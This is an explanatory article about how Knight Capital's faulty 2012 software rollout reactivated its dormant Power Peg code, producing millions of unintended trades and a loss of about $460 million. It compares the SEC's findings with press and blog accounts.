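# How Knight Capital's August 2012 deployment error reactivated the dormant Power Peg code

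## What did Knight's order router do, and what was Power Peg?

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest stock-trading firms in the United States, sent millions of unintended orders to the market. While handling 212 small orders from retail customers, its software completed more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with billions of dollars in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million on them. The orders came from Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers.

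These figures, and most of what outsiders know about the failure, come from one document, the Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, issued the order on 16 October 2013 to settle charges that Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers with direct market access to keep controls against erroneous orders and excessive exposure. Knight accepted a censure and a $12 million penalty "without admitting or denying the findings". No judge tested the SEC's version against a defence, and the order does not name the witnesses or internal records behind its facts.

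Knight's silence afterwards is poor evidence that it agreed. Under a policy dating from 1972, the SEC settled such cases only if the other party promised not to deny the allegations in public. Knight's successor, KCG Holdings, said it was "pleased to put the events" behind it, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). The SEC dropped the policy in May 2026 and will not enforce the old promises either, according to the law firm Troutman's *SEC Formally Rescinds ‘No Deny’ Settlement Policy* (2026), so a settling firm can now dispute its order openly. The Knight order is still the most detailed official account, but the SEC wrote it to prove violations of a rule, and it covers the controls Knight lacked in far more detail than why Knight's staff acted as they did. Within two weeks, a web engineer objected in the Kitchen Soap blog post *Counterfactual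 Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that the order could not serve as a post-mortem.

### The firm and its router

At any moment, a traded share has a bid, the highest price anyone is offering to pay for it, and an ask (or offer), the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell it. Knight's main business was market making, which means quoting both prices and standing ready to trade at either. A market maker earns the difference when it buys at the bid and sells at the ask.

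Ordinary investors placed orders with a broker such as Fidelity or E*Trade, which passed them on to Knight. Knight paid brokers for these orders, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes*, published the day after the failure. Six weeks before the failure, Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce (2012), told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce* that the firm traded about 19,000 securities and typically executed some 4 million trades a day. An execution is a completed trade, and one order may produce none, one or several. On 1 August, a single faulty function produced about as many executions before mid-morning as the whole firm normally did in a day. According to the SEC, Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about 10% of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012.

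Knight could fill a retail order itself, from its own account, at the best quoted price or slightly better. It could also send the order out to an exchange or another trading venue. SMARS, an automated router, was one of its main systems for doing that, and by itself accounted for about 1% or more of trading in listed US shares. (The SEC never spelled out the acronym.)

Suppose a customer wants to buy 400 shares of a stock and Knight does not fill the order itself. Sellers are offering 100 shares at $10.01, 100 at $10.03 and 200 at $10.05. (These sample quotes come from a table Joyce gave the subcommittee for an unrelated argument about off-exchange trading.) Another part of Knight's platform sends SMARS an order to buy 400 shares, called the parent order. Because no single offer is large enough, SMARS sends out three smaller orders, called child orders, for 100, 100 and 200 shares. If all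 three execute in full, the customer has 400 shares at an average price of $10.035 and the parent order is filled.

Orders often fill less neatly than this. Another buyer may reach the last offer first, so the third child order buys only 150 shares. The router must then send another child order for the missing 50, and it needs a running count of the shares already bought to calculate that number. The router also needs the count to determine when to stop, because without the count, it cannot distinguish a complete parent order from one it has barely begun to fill.

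### A new program with a fixed start date

Knight changed this part of SMARS in 2012 because the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was starting a program to win back some retail orders, which had largely stopped reaching exchanges. The SEC's approval of the program, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC* (2012), cited a review showing that eight retail brokers sent nearly all their customers' market orders to off-exchange market makers. Knight was one of the largest of these market makers, and Fortune described the program as partly an attempt to take business from it.

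The Retail Liquidity Program (RLP) let trading firms post hidden orders on the exchange at prices at least a tenth of a cent per share better than the best public quote. The exchange announced that such an order existed in a given stock, and on which side, but kept its price and size secret. Only orders from natural persons, with no trading algorithm behind them, could trade against it. The broker chose whether to cancel any unfilled shares, try the other orders on the exchange, or let the exchange route them to other markets. If the best public offer was $10.01, a hidden order at $10.009 would save a buyer of 400 shares 40 cents. Joyce had used the same $10.009 as an example of what a market maker might already give such a buyer, and the SEC expected the program to "closely replicate" off-exchange trading.

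Knight opposed the idea. It had written to the SEC urging a full study first, and Joyce repeated the objection in his June testimony, arguing that a trial on one venue would produce little useful data. The SEC approved a one-year pilot on 3 July, and the exchange's parent company, NYSE Euronext, announced that it expected to start on 1 August.

That left firms four weeks, and some of the details arrived late. NYSE sent member firms its instructions, *Technical Changes in Support of Retail Order Program* (2012), on 17 July. The exchange filed the program's fees a day later, according to an SEC notice (2012). Critics soon blamed the timetable. Fortune reported on 8 August that James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, faulted the exchange for opening the program in all stocks at once, when exchanges usually begin with a few test stocks. NYSE officials replied that the plan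 had been public since October 2011, that Knight had tested the system successfully earlier in the year, and that they had told firms to begin with only a few stocks.

The exchange has the stronger argument. The message formats in its July notice came from specifications dated 26 January, and Knight's rivals, who had the same deadline, do not appear to have had similar trouble. Participation was also optional. But the exchange had set the start date, and a firm that wanted its customers in the program from the first morning needed working software by then. Knight wanted this, so it wrote new code for SMARS.

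### Power Peg from 2003 to July 2012

The new code was meant to replace Power Peg. The SEC described Power Peg as a function inside SMARS that sent child orders and counted the shares bought or sold, but did not indicate who at Knight had used it or why.

The only real description of Power Peg is second-hand at best. It comes from *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a November 2023 post on the blog *Speculative Branches*, which the engineer Nima Badizadegan based on public sources and the recollections of people who had worked at Knight. The post describes Power Peg as an order type from the very early 2000s for making markets by hand. A trader opened an order at a chosen price, and SMARS renewed it at the same price each time somebody traded against it, until the trader cancelled it or the total reached some very large number. Traders usually use "pegged order" to mean one whose price moves with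 the market, as in Nasdaq's *Market Maker PEG Order*, where the exchange adjusts the price. Power Peg, as Badizadegan describes it, kept the price fixed and replenished the shares.

The story is plausible, but it is only a reasonable guess at what Power Peg did for traders. Around 2000 Knight was purely a wholesale market maker, with about 400 employees and human traders, according to a case from that period by FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator. The story also roughly fits the SEC's description, if the very large number was the size of the parent order. And it would help explain the scale of the disaster, since a function built to renew its own orders depends heavily on the mechanism that stops it. But Badizadegan calls the account "second- or third-hand", and it contains plain errors. It gives SMARS ten servers where the SEC found eight, mistakes the RLP for a new business of Knight's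 own, and opens by saying the loss bankrupted the company, which in fact raised about $400 million within days and went on trading.

According to the SEC, while Knight still used Power Peg, a cumulative quantity function counted the executed shares and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full, which would have been at 400 shares in the example above. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but chose to leave the code on its live trading servers, where an order with the right setting could still start it.

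In 2005 Knight wanted the counter for another application, so it moved the counting to an earlier point in the SMARS code and accidentally disabled it for Power Peg. The SEC did not publish the code or explain how the move broke the link. Knight did not retest Power Peg afterwards, so nobody there learned that the function, if it ever ran again, would not stop sending orders once a 400-share order had been filled. In Badizadegan's more damaging account, the tests for Power Peg began to fail during the 2005 work, and staff discarded that warning by deleting the tests because the function was out of use. The SEC found only that Knight did not retest it.

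In its press release on the settlement, the SEC (2013) named this change as one of Knight's two "critical technology missteps", along with the faulty installation of July 2012. J. R. Varma's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (jrvarma.in) called the 2005 change the biggest failure, because a firm should test any code it leaves in a system, used or not. There is a good case for that ranking, since with its counter intact, Power Peg might have mishandled a stray retail order but would have stopped at the right number of shares. Deleting the function in 2003 would have been safer still. Varma also noted a difficulty for the SEC, which adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, years after the 2003 and 2005 decisions. The SEC therefore charged that Knight, once the rule applied, had no adequate controls to stop leftover code from starting up.

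Power Peg then sat unused until the summer of 2012, when Knight planned to delete it and put the RLP code in its place. Orders sent to SMARS carried a flag, a yes/no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight's programmers reused this flag so that "yes" would now call the RLP function. According to Badizadegan, they did this because the order format had no spare flags left, which the SEC neither confirmed nor contradicted. Reusing a setting is not unusual in itself. In a notice of 17 July, the NYSE reassigned billing code "8" from one class of trades to the new retail ones and moved the old class to "0".

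The changeover was dangerous because an order carried only the "yes", which didn't show which of the two meanings the sender intended. A server with the new software would treat it as a retail order for the RLP, but a server with the old software would start Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. The plan was safe only if Knight replaced the code on all eight servers before the first such order arrived, but it replaced the code on only seven.

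## How did one missed server turn 212 orders into four million trades?

Knight began installing the new code on Friday 27 July 2012, three trading days before the Retail Liquidity Program (RLP) opened. It copied the code to a few SMARS servers at a time on successive days. According to the SEC, a Knight technician did not copy it to the eighth server. No second technician reviewed the work, and nobody at Knight realised that the eighth server still had Power Peg and lacked the RLP function.

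Firms install software in stages so that a fault in the new version shows up on one or two machines before it reaches the rest. Knight's new version worked, but staging could not expose a server that the technician had skipped, and it may have helped to hide the mistake. For several days some servers were supposed to be running the old code, so a skipped server would have looked like one scheduled for a later stage. The eighth server would not have malfunctioned during those days, because RLP orders did not start until 1 August.

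Badizadegan, writing second-hand on Speculative Branches, adds that Knight ran the new software for three days without errors and tried some RLP orders on one live server. That server had the new code, so the test succeeded. If this happened, it gave Knight good reason to trust the RLP function but no information about its other servers.

Knight had no written procedures for developing or installing code on SMARS, although other groups at the firm had them for their systems. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring "a simple double-check" could have caught the missed server and averted the failure. Comparing the software on the eight servers would have shown that one differed. The SEC did not explain why the SMARS group had no such rule, or say whether the technician forgot the server, misread a list or believed that the copy had gone through.

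### The flag and the two versions of the code

What happened to an order on 1 August depended on its flag and on the code of the server that received it.

| | Flag off | Flag on |
|---|---|---|
| **Old code** (eighth server) | Ordinary routing | Power Peg starts |
| **New code** (other seven servers) | Ordinary routing | RLP function starts |

Power Peg starts only when a server runs the old code with the flag on. Knight had run the old code for years with the flag off, and the seven updated servers processed their RLP orders correctly. The two conditions could occur together only when a customer's RLP order reached a server with the old code, which happened on the program's first morning.

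### A 500-share order, with and without the counter

Knight's code is not public, so this example only illustrates the effect of the lost counter. A customer wants to buy 500 shares. Power Peg sends child orders for 100 shares each, one after another, and each executes in full.

In the original design, the counter adds 100 after each execution, and Power Peg compares the total with 500 before sending more orders. Suppose that after the 2005 change, the program counts only once, when the parent order arrives. Power Peg then reads zero every time it checks.

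| Child order | Shares bought | Working counter | Moved counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Reads 100: send another | Reads 0: send another |
| 2 | 200 | Reads 200: send another | Reads 0: send another |
| 3 | 300 | Reads 300: send another | Reads 0: send another |
| 4 | 400 | Reads 400: send another | Reads 0: send another |
| 5 | 500 | Reads 500: stop | Reads 0: send another |
| 6 | 600 | Never sent | Reads 0: send another |
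| 7 | 700 | Never sent | Reads 0: send another |

With the working counter, the customer gets 500 shares from five child orders and the sending stops, but with the moved counter, a sixth child order goes out like the first and nothing in the process ends the sending. Each child order in this example is an ordinary order for 100 shares. Only the number of orders is wrong, and an exchange that receives one cannot tell that the customer already has all the shares.

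The SEC found that another part of Knight's order handling system registered that the parent orders were filled but did not notify SMARS. In the example, that part would mark the order complete at 500 shares while SMARS went on buying. The SEC did not name this part of the system or say whether Knight had ever meant it to notify SMARS. When Power Peg was in use, SMARS kept its own count of filled shares, so the lack of a notification may have been harmless then.

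Badizadegan writes on Speculative Branches that the 2005 work also broke the code that reported Power Peg's positions back to Knight's trading strategies, the programs that decided what to buy and sell. By his account, those programs therefore had incorrect information about what the firm owned. His claim and the SEC's finding could both be true if they concern different systems, but no official source supports his claim.

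### The totals

According to the SEC, the more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks totaled over 397 million shares. Each of the 212 parent orders produced about 18,900 executions on average, and the average execution was about 99 shares. Over about 45 minutes, the rate was about 1,480 executions a second. These averages are rough because they are based on rounded totals.

The average of 99 shares is close to 100, the standard trading unit for most US stocks, which suggests that Power Peg mostly sent child orders of about that size. (Larger orders that filled in pieces could give the same average.) The overall rate works out to about seven executions a second for each of the 212 parent orders. At that pace, the 500-share order above would be full in under a second. If Power Peg kept buying for the rest of the 45 minutes, it would buy about 1.9 million shares.

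The SEC said that Knight received the 212 orders before the market opened and that they were intended for the opening auction, in which an exchange matches waiting orders at a single price to start the day. It did not say how many of them went to the eighth server. The 212 appear to include orders that ran on the other seven servers after Knight's rollback reactivated Power Peg there. The missed server started the failure but probably did not produce all four million trades by itself.

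Retellings often describe the four million trades as four million orders. The SEC did this in its own press release, writing that the router sent "more than 4 million orders into the market". In the settled order, the SEC reports 4 million executions and gives the number of child orders only as "millions". The two numbers can differ because one child order can execute in several pieces or not at all. The settled order is the better source because it contains the formal findings, which the press release only summarises.

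### Did Knight release a test program?

Knight said little in public at first, and outsiders tried to work out the cause from the trades. Several suspected a test. Two days after the failure, The Register's *How one bad algorithm cost traders $440m* (2012) blamed a faulty test of new trading software, relying on the writer's friend, who worked in trading technology. An anonymous technologist quoted in Computerwoche's *Software Testing Lessons Learned From Knight Capital Fiasco* also thought a test program might have gone live.

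The fullest version came from Nanex, which sells and analyses market data. Its main example was the power company Exelon, whose shares traded 39 to 40 times a second in Nanex's charts, as if somebody were buying at the ask, selling at the bid almost at once, and repeating. The International Business Times reported Nanex's estimate that each pair of trades lost about 15 cents, presumably per share, so a pair of 100-share trades would lose $15.

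No sensible trading strategy does this, so Nanex looked for a program that might be designed to do it. In an analysis that Tyler Durden of the finance blog ZeroHedge reposted, Nanex proposed that Knight had written test software to send patterns of buy and sell orders to its new RLP program in the laboratory. Nanex called this software "the Tester" and suggested that somebody had included it in the release by mistake, so that it started trading with real money. The blog post *Accidental Deployment* (2012) quoted the theory on 7 August.

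About a week later, Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software* gave a different explanation, citing two unnamed people who said that installing a new program had reactivated old software. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* quoted a similar report from the Wall Street Journal. These accounts were close to what the SEC found fourteen months later.

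The people who spoke to Bloomberg News were less reliable on the numbers. They said the old system multiplied trades by one thousand. If they meant shares, the 212 parent orders would have averaged about 1,870 shares each, which is possible, but the SEC did not publish the order sizes. Nothing in the SEC's account would have fixed the multiple at a thousand, though. Without a counter, the multiple depended on the size of each order and how long Power Peg ran.

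Nanex correctly concluded that software that should not have been running in the live market had started up alongside the RLP release, that it did not keep track of what it had bought, and that Knight's staff would have suspected the new program first. But Nanex identified this software as the Tester, an extra program inside the release that generated its own orders. The SEC found that it was old code, which the release had failed to replace on one server, and that it acted on real customers' orders.

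The positions Knight was left with are stronger evidence against the theory. A program that alternately buys and sells the same stock should end up with roughly as many shares as it started with. The SEC found that Knight had bought far more than it sold in 80 stocks and sold far more than it bought in the other 74, leaving it with positions worth billions of dollars in total. Power Peg would produce that result because a customer's order to buy leads only to more buying, and an order to sell only to more selling. Nanex allowed for some leftover positions in stocks where other firms took the Tester's orders, but alternating trades would still mostly have cancelled out.

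Nanex's use of Exelon was also inconsistent. It first presented the stock as an example of how Knight lost money. The analysis that Durden reposted instead used Exelon and Nokia as examples of stocks in which Knight's own RLP program took the other side of the Tester's orders, so that Knight was trading with itself and lost nothing. Nanex's timing also fits poorly with the SEC's finding that the failure lasted about 45 minutes, because Nanex believed that Knight had found and stopped the program just before 10:00, about half an hour after the open.

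The SEC did not explain the Exelon pattern. Public trade data show prices and sizes but do not identify the traders, so some of the trades may have belonged to other firms. Power Peg may also have been processing two Exelon orders at once, one to buy and one to sell. There were 212 parent orders in 154 stocks, so some stocks must have had more than one. Two such orders would produce steady buying at the ask and selling at the bid without any test program. This is speculation, but it requires nothing beyond what the SEC found.

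Many later case studies, including some written for university courses, describe Power Peg itself as a test program that Knight built to buy high and sell low in a laboratory, so that the firm could see how its other software reacted. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) call it "a dormant test module not intended for production" in *Software is Infrastructure*. This account closely resembles Nanex's description of its Tester, but Nanex never mentioned Power Peg, and there is no clear evidence that one story came from the other.

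The SEC never called Power Peg a test program, and a program meant only to move prices in a laboratory would hardly need a counter that stopped it once an order was filled. Badizadegan describes it on Speculative Branches as a tool for traders. Knight could also have used Power Peg in tests at some point, but no good source supports that claim.

### Did a deployment script fail silently?

Another popular story is about how the technician missed the server. It goes back at least to Badizadegan's November 2023 post on Speculative Branches. According to him, Knight's official procedure was to log in to each machine with SSH, a standard tool for controlling another computer over a network, and copy the software by hand. To avoid missing a machine, the operations team had written a short script to do the copying. On 27 July, one server was down for maintenance and refused the connection. The script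 skipped it, updated the others and reported success, and the server later came back with the old code.

This story is attractive because it explains why a technician might have believed the job was done. It would also affect the remedy. If the technician forgot a server, the obvious remedy is a second person or a better checklist, but if a script wrongly reported success, the second person would have to inspect the servers as well as the script's report.

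But the details do not match the official account. Badizadegan counts ten SMARS servers, while the SEC found eight. He also says one person updated them all in a single run on 27 July, but the SEC found that Knight installed the code in stages over successive days. The SEC mentioned neither a script nor a server under maintenance. Bloomberg News reported in August 2012 that Knight's staff had looked through "eight sets of software" to find the fault, which may be an early reference to the eight servers.

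The SEC did not mention a script, but that does not disprove the story. Knight lacked a second check whether the technician copied the files by hand or with a script, and to prove its case the SEC had to show only that this check was missing. But an untested script that reported success after a failure would have been excellent evidence of poor controls, and it would be odd for investigators who knew of one to leave it out. Joyce's remark to Bloomberg Television the day after the failure, that it was "more of a networking problem", is weak evidence of a lost connection, because it is vague and he was contrasting the problem with a fault in Knight's trading models. The script is best treated as a rumour that may be true.

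Recent papers have presented the silent script failure as fact. Bernardi and colleagues write that Knight installed the code manually and that "the deployment script failed silently", without explaining how both could be true. Borrill (2026), in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, attributes the failure to a script that "failed silently when SSH connections dropped". He gives the correct number of servers, but his only cited source is the SEC's press release, which contains nothing about a script or a dropped connection.

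## Why did the warnings, the risk controls and the rollback fail to stop it?

Knight had a sign of the missed server an hour and a half before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending automated e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff. The SEC found that the faulty installation had caused the messages and that they gave Knight a chance to correct the code before trading began. Nobody acted on them in time or used them after the open to diagnose the problem.

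Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them when they came in. The wording may not have helped, because Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier and a reader who recognised the name could have thought it was supposed to be "disabled". John Allspaw, the engineer who wrote the Kitchen Soap post, asked whether Knight's system had sent such messages before and whether the recipients trusted them. The SEC answered neither question. The first matters because 97 e-mails would be easier to overlook if staff usually received several hundred than if they usually received none.

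The messages came from orders that were eligible for the RLP but marked for pre-market trading, the session before 9:30. In a footnote, the SEC distinguished these from the 212 orders that Power Peg later processed. It did not explain why the messages described Power Peg as "disabled" before the open when it ran afterward. Perhaps the old code refused orders outside normal trading hours and the system reported each refusal as "disabled", which would fit the timing but is a guess.

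Badizadegan does not mention the e-mails in his account on Speculative Branches. He writes that RLP orders began arriving at 8:01 and that the servers handled them just as they had in testing. The morning probably looked that way to anyone who had not opened the e-mails.

### The controls at the open

Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally. These checks ran before orders reached SMARS, and there was no error to catch at that stage because the 212 parent orders were small, genuine requests from customers. The error began inside SMARS, where Knight's controls were much weaker.

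SMARS had a price cap. When a parent order arrived, the cap kept its limit price within 9.5% of the best offer for a purchase or the best bid for a sale, which also limited the price of its child orders. With a best offer of $10.00, SMARS could pay up to $10.95. But the cap did not cover opening-auction orders that Knight received before the market opened, such as the 212 parent orders.

The price cap would probably not have helped much, because it limited the price of each order and not the number of orders. Power Peg could have kept buying at $10.50 all morning. The SEC counted 37 stocks in which the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The cap might have slowed Power Peg in roughly those stocks, about a quarter of the 154.

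Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, which would have been far more effective. In the earlier example of a 500-share order, this check would have blocked the sixth child order because the customer already had all 500 shares. It would have had to allow replacements for child orders that failed to fill, but it would have worked without any information about Power Peg, the flag or the missed server. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router itself behaved abnormally.

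The unwanted shares went into the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily held several kinds of positions, including executions that its systems could not match to an unfilled parent order. Once a customer's 500-share order was filled, every further purchase fell into that category. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, the combined value of shares bought and shares sold short, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, the firm was about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, a gross position more than 3,000 times the limit.

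Those positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit almost at once. Even at a hundredth of that pace, it would have passed the limit in under a minute and a half. Stopping the whole router at $2 million might have been impractical because the account also held other positions, but a much higher limit would have worked too. At the average pace, a firm-wide threshold of $500 million would have cut off trading in under four minutes. Knight had no firm-wide threshold that automatically stopped trading, although one of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

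That left Knight relying on staff to watch PMON, its tool for monitoring positions after trades had executed. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account at the open. But PMON sent no automatic alerts and did not display limits, so a viewer had to know that this account was supposed to stay under $2 million. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. Because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

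### The search for the fault

The New York Stock Exchange also noticed, and its chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said that it contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell, according to *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (2012), a New York Times report by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted on Slashdot, put the call at about 9:35 and reported that Knight's traders and supervisors had trouble working out which of their systems was at fault.

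At first the exchange could do little by itself. Most of its measures against erratic trading depended on price swings, but the early sign of trouble at Knight was volume, according to another New York Times report, *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* (2012). The circuit breakers for individual stocks did not operate during the first 15 minutes of trading.

Badizadegan gives the only account of the search from inside the firm, and it is again second-hand. He writes that staff first suspected new and experimental trading algorithms and shut those off, but left the RLP running because it had passed its trial period. Engineers then found from debugging logs that orders were leaving the trading systems correctly but SMARS was filling them many times over. His account fits the SEC's finding that the 33 Account hid the source of the positions, and Bloomberg News's report of a search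 through eight sets of software.

Other traders could not understand why Knight had kept trading while it searched for the problem. Several told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that a trading firm normally has a single command that stops everything. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm until the year before, said he would have been surprised if the problem had lasted even a minute or two.

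The SEC's explanation is that Knight had no supervisory procedures for such an incident. Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market, and had given the team no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. On average, SMARS added about $150 million in unwanted positions every minute that the team spent looking for the fault. An engineer who did not yet know this, and whose usual job was to keep the router running, could easily have thought it safer to look for the bug than to disconnect the router.

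### The rollback

At some point that morning, Knight removed the new RLP code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Engineers often try a rollback early when trouble follows a release, and the RLP had opened that morning. Allspaw asked whether anyone should be surprised that a team in this position went back to the last version known to work.

The rollback made the problem worse because Knight had changed two things and reversed only one of them. It had put new code on seven servers, and orders had begun arriving with the flag on. Removing the new code returned those servers to the old version, but flagged orders kept coming. In the earlier table of code and flag, the seven servers moved from "RLP function starts" to "Power Peg starts", so flagged orders could now start Power Peg on all eight servers.

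Some other steps would probably have worked, judging by the SEC's description of the system. Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would have stopped every child order at once, even if nobody understood the fault, but it would also have delayed the genuine orders SMARS was handling. Clearing the flag in the systems that fed SMARS would have prevented new orders from starting Power Peg under either version of the code, though orders already running might have continued until somebody cancelled them or restarted the servers. Before the rollback, shutting down the eighth server would also have been enough, but only if someone had known that it differed from the rest.

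The SEC's account of the rollback does not fit neatly with its account of the 212 orders. The SEC said the rollback caused "additional incoming parent orders" to activate Power Peg. It also said Power Peg processed 212 parent orders, which Knight received before the market opened. If both statements about the 212 are exact, those orders cannot include any that arrived after the rollback.

One possible explanation is that some of the 212 orders were still waiting in Knight's systems and reached the seven servers only after the old code was back. Another is that the SEC's description of the 212 orders was true of most of them but not all. The SEC may also have left out later orders that started Power Peg, which would make 212 too low. The SEC did not publish order times, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, but the first assumes the fewest mistakes in the official account.

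On 2 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that the erroneous orders were related to its installation of trading software, which it had since removed from its systems. Readers would naturally have concluded that removing the software had stopped the orders.

### When did the trading stop, and who stopped it?

The SEC gave clock times only for the first e-mails and the market open, and said the failure lasted about 45 minutes. The other times come from journalists and outside traders, including Steven Spencer. His *Knight Falls*, written the next day, describes his trading desk trying to find out why prices were behaving so strangely.

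| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 | The "Power Peg disabled" e-mails begin | SEC |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the erroneous trading starts | SEC |
| First minute | Trading in all stocks is 12% above the average of the previous seven days | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| Third minute | Trading is 116% above that average | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| About 9:35 | The exchange calls Knight | Wall Street Journal, quoted on Slashdot |
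| 9:48 and 9:52 | Trading drops suddenly and then resumes | Nanex, reposted by Durden |
| 9:58 | Volume peaks, six times greater than average | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| Just before 10:00 | Nanex believes Knight stopped the program | Nanex, reposted by Durden |
| By 10:00 | Spencer's desk hears that Knight's software is malfunctioning | Spencer |
| About 10:15 | Volume nears its average; Knight uses its kill switch | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues; Speculative Branches |

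Nanex puts the end about 15 minutes earlier than the usual time. Trading volume fell sharply after 9:58 but didn't get close to normal until 10:15, which partly explains the difference. Knight may have stopped most of its orders shortly before 10:00 and the rest later. But the volume figures cover everyone's trading on the exchange, and many investors had noticed the odd trades and were trying to profit from them, so total volume may not have peaked when Knight's own orders did.

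No source gives a time for the rollback, but around 9:50 is a reasonable conjecture. Nanex read the dips at 9:48 and 9:52 as Knight restarting its system, and removing software from seven servers would probably have meant restarting them. The climb to a peak at 9:58 would be expected if Power Peg had just started on those machines. Badizadegan also writes that the trouble accelerated after the rollback, though he is wrong that it spread to seemingly every stock on the market, since the SEC counted only 154. Nanex's explanation of the trading was wrong in other respects, so its reading of the dips may be wrong too.

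The sources also disagree about who stopped the trading. The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending the orders, and Badizadegan wrote that the company used its kill switch. *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles* credits the exchange with shutting down Knight's trading after about 45 minutes, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the exchange called several times before deciding to shut the firm off. Both accounts may be right, because the exchange could block Knight only from its own market. Knight's router, SMARS, also sent orders to other venues, and only Knight could stop it.

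### Could Knight have prevented it?

The SEC named three measures that "could have" caught the fault or averted the disaster: a second check of the installation, a procedure for monitoring the e-mails, and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. Allspaw objected that such statements describe events that did not happen and don't explain why Knight's staff acted as they did. People generally do what makes sense to them given their goals and what they can see at the time. Anyone who knows how the day ended will find the critical moments obvious and will tend to judge decisions by their outcome. He asked readers whether they would think Knight equally careless if it had lost $1,000.

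He is right about the e-mails. A monitoring procedure would have helped only if someone had picked out these messages, recognised the name of an abandoned function, and inferred that one of the eight servers had the wrong code, all within 89 minutes. The SEC did not show that this was likely. He is also right about the rollback. The SEC reported that it made things worse but did not say what staff had seen that made it look like a good idea, and a firm needs to know that to avoid the same mistake.

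The other two measures were more likely to have worked, though neither was certain to. A second check would have helped only if it covered the servers themselves. Even if a retest in 2005 had shown that the function was broken, Knight might not have fixed it, because nobody was using it.

Allspaw's argument is weakest on the automatic limits. He wrote that nothing in the SEC's section on capital thresholds "had much value in explanation or prevention", but that section best explains why a mistake on one server grew into billions of dollars of positions. An automatic limit does not depend on anybody noticing an e-mail or guessing the cause correctly under pressure, and it would have worked just as well against a different bug. A commenter on his post who signed as JC made much the same point, that the SEC had required independent controls at the gateway to the market in 2010 because routers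 go wrong in ways their builders do not foresee. Allspaw replied that the rule was far from exact, since it left each firm to decide what threshold was "appropriate". That is true, but Knight had no firm-wide threshold at all that could stop an order.

This criticism does not depend on hindsight either. The SEC dated the violation from 14 July 2011, when firms first had to comply with the Market Access Rule, more than a year before the failure. An inspector could have found the missing stop on any day in between. The SEC's date contradicts Allspaw's suggestion that, by the SEC's reasoning, Knight's controls must have been appropriate until the day they failed.

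Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when its Lead Market Making desk lost nearly $7.5 million. The desk had generated automated quotes on a Monday morning using made-up data left over from a weekend disaster recovery test. Knight responded by restricting the quoting system to market hours, making it stop quoting after an execution, and adding a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing only that exact problem and not asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

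Allspaw considers picking out such past events textbook hindsight bias, but Knight could have learned from October 2011 without foreseeing August 2012. It had just seen an automated system trade on invalid data with nothing in place to stop it, and the same desk had more erroneous trades in the months before July 2012. Knight's changes were sensible for that desk, but the SEC did not explain why nobody looked beyond it.

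The SEC's order partly answers Allspaw's question about what gave Knight confidence in its systems. The relevant passage is its account of Knight's compliance reviews, which Allspaw skipped as "just more about compliance". Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance, business and technology staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm complied. Because the inventory covered only existing controls, it could not reveal any that Knight had never built. The staff did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. In March 2012 eight senior employees and Joyce signed off on the controls, believing that Knight met the rule.

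## How large was the loss, and what made it up?

Knight ended the 45 minutes about $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion short in the other 74, according to the SEC. A firm is long a stock when it owns shares, so it loses money if the price falls. It is short when it has sold shares it does not own. It must borrow shares to deliver to the buyer and buy replacements later, so it loses money if the price rises.

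Nobody at Knight chose the long or short positions, which followed the direction of customers' orders. The short sales also broke separate rules that require a broker to mark short sales as short and to have good reason to think it can borrow the shares before selling them. Knight marked these sales as "long" and had not arranged to borrow any shares, and the SEC charged it with both violations.

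A general move in the market could not have caused a loss this large, because Knight's long and short positions nearly balanced. If every stock had fallen by 1%, Knight would have lost $35 million on its long positions and gained $31.5 million on its short ones, a net loss of $3.5 million. Knight eventually put its trading loss at $457.6 million, about 7% of the combined positions of $6.65 billion. It lost the money by buying individual stocks at high prices and selling others at low ones.

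### How unwanted trades became a loss

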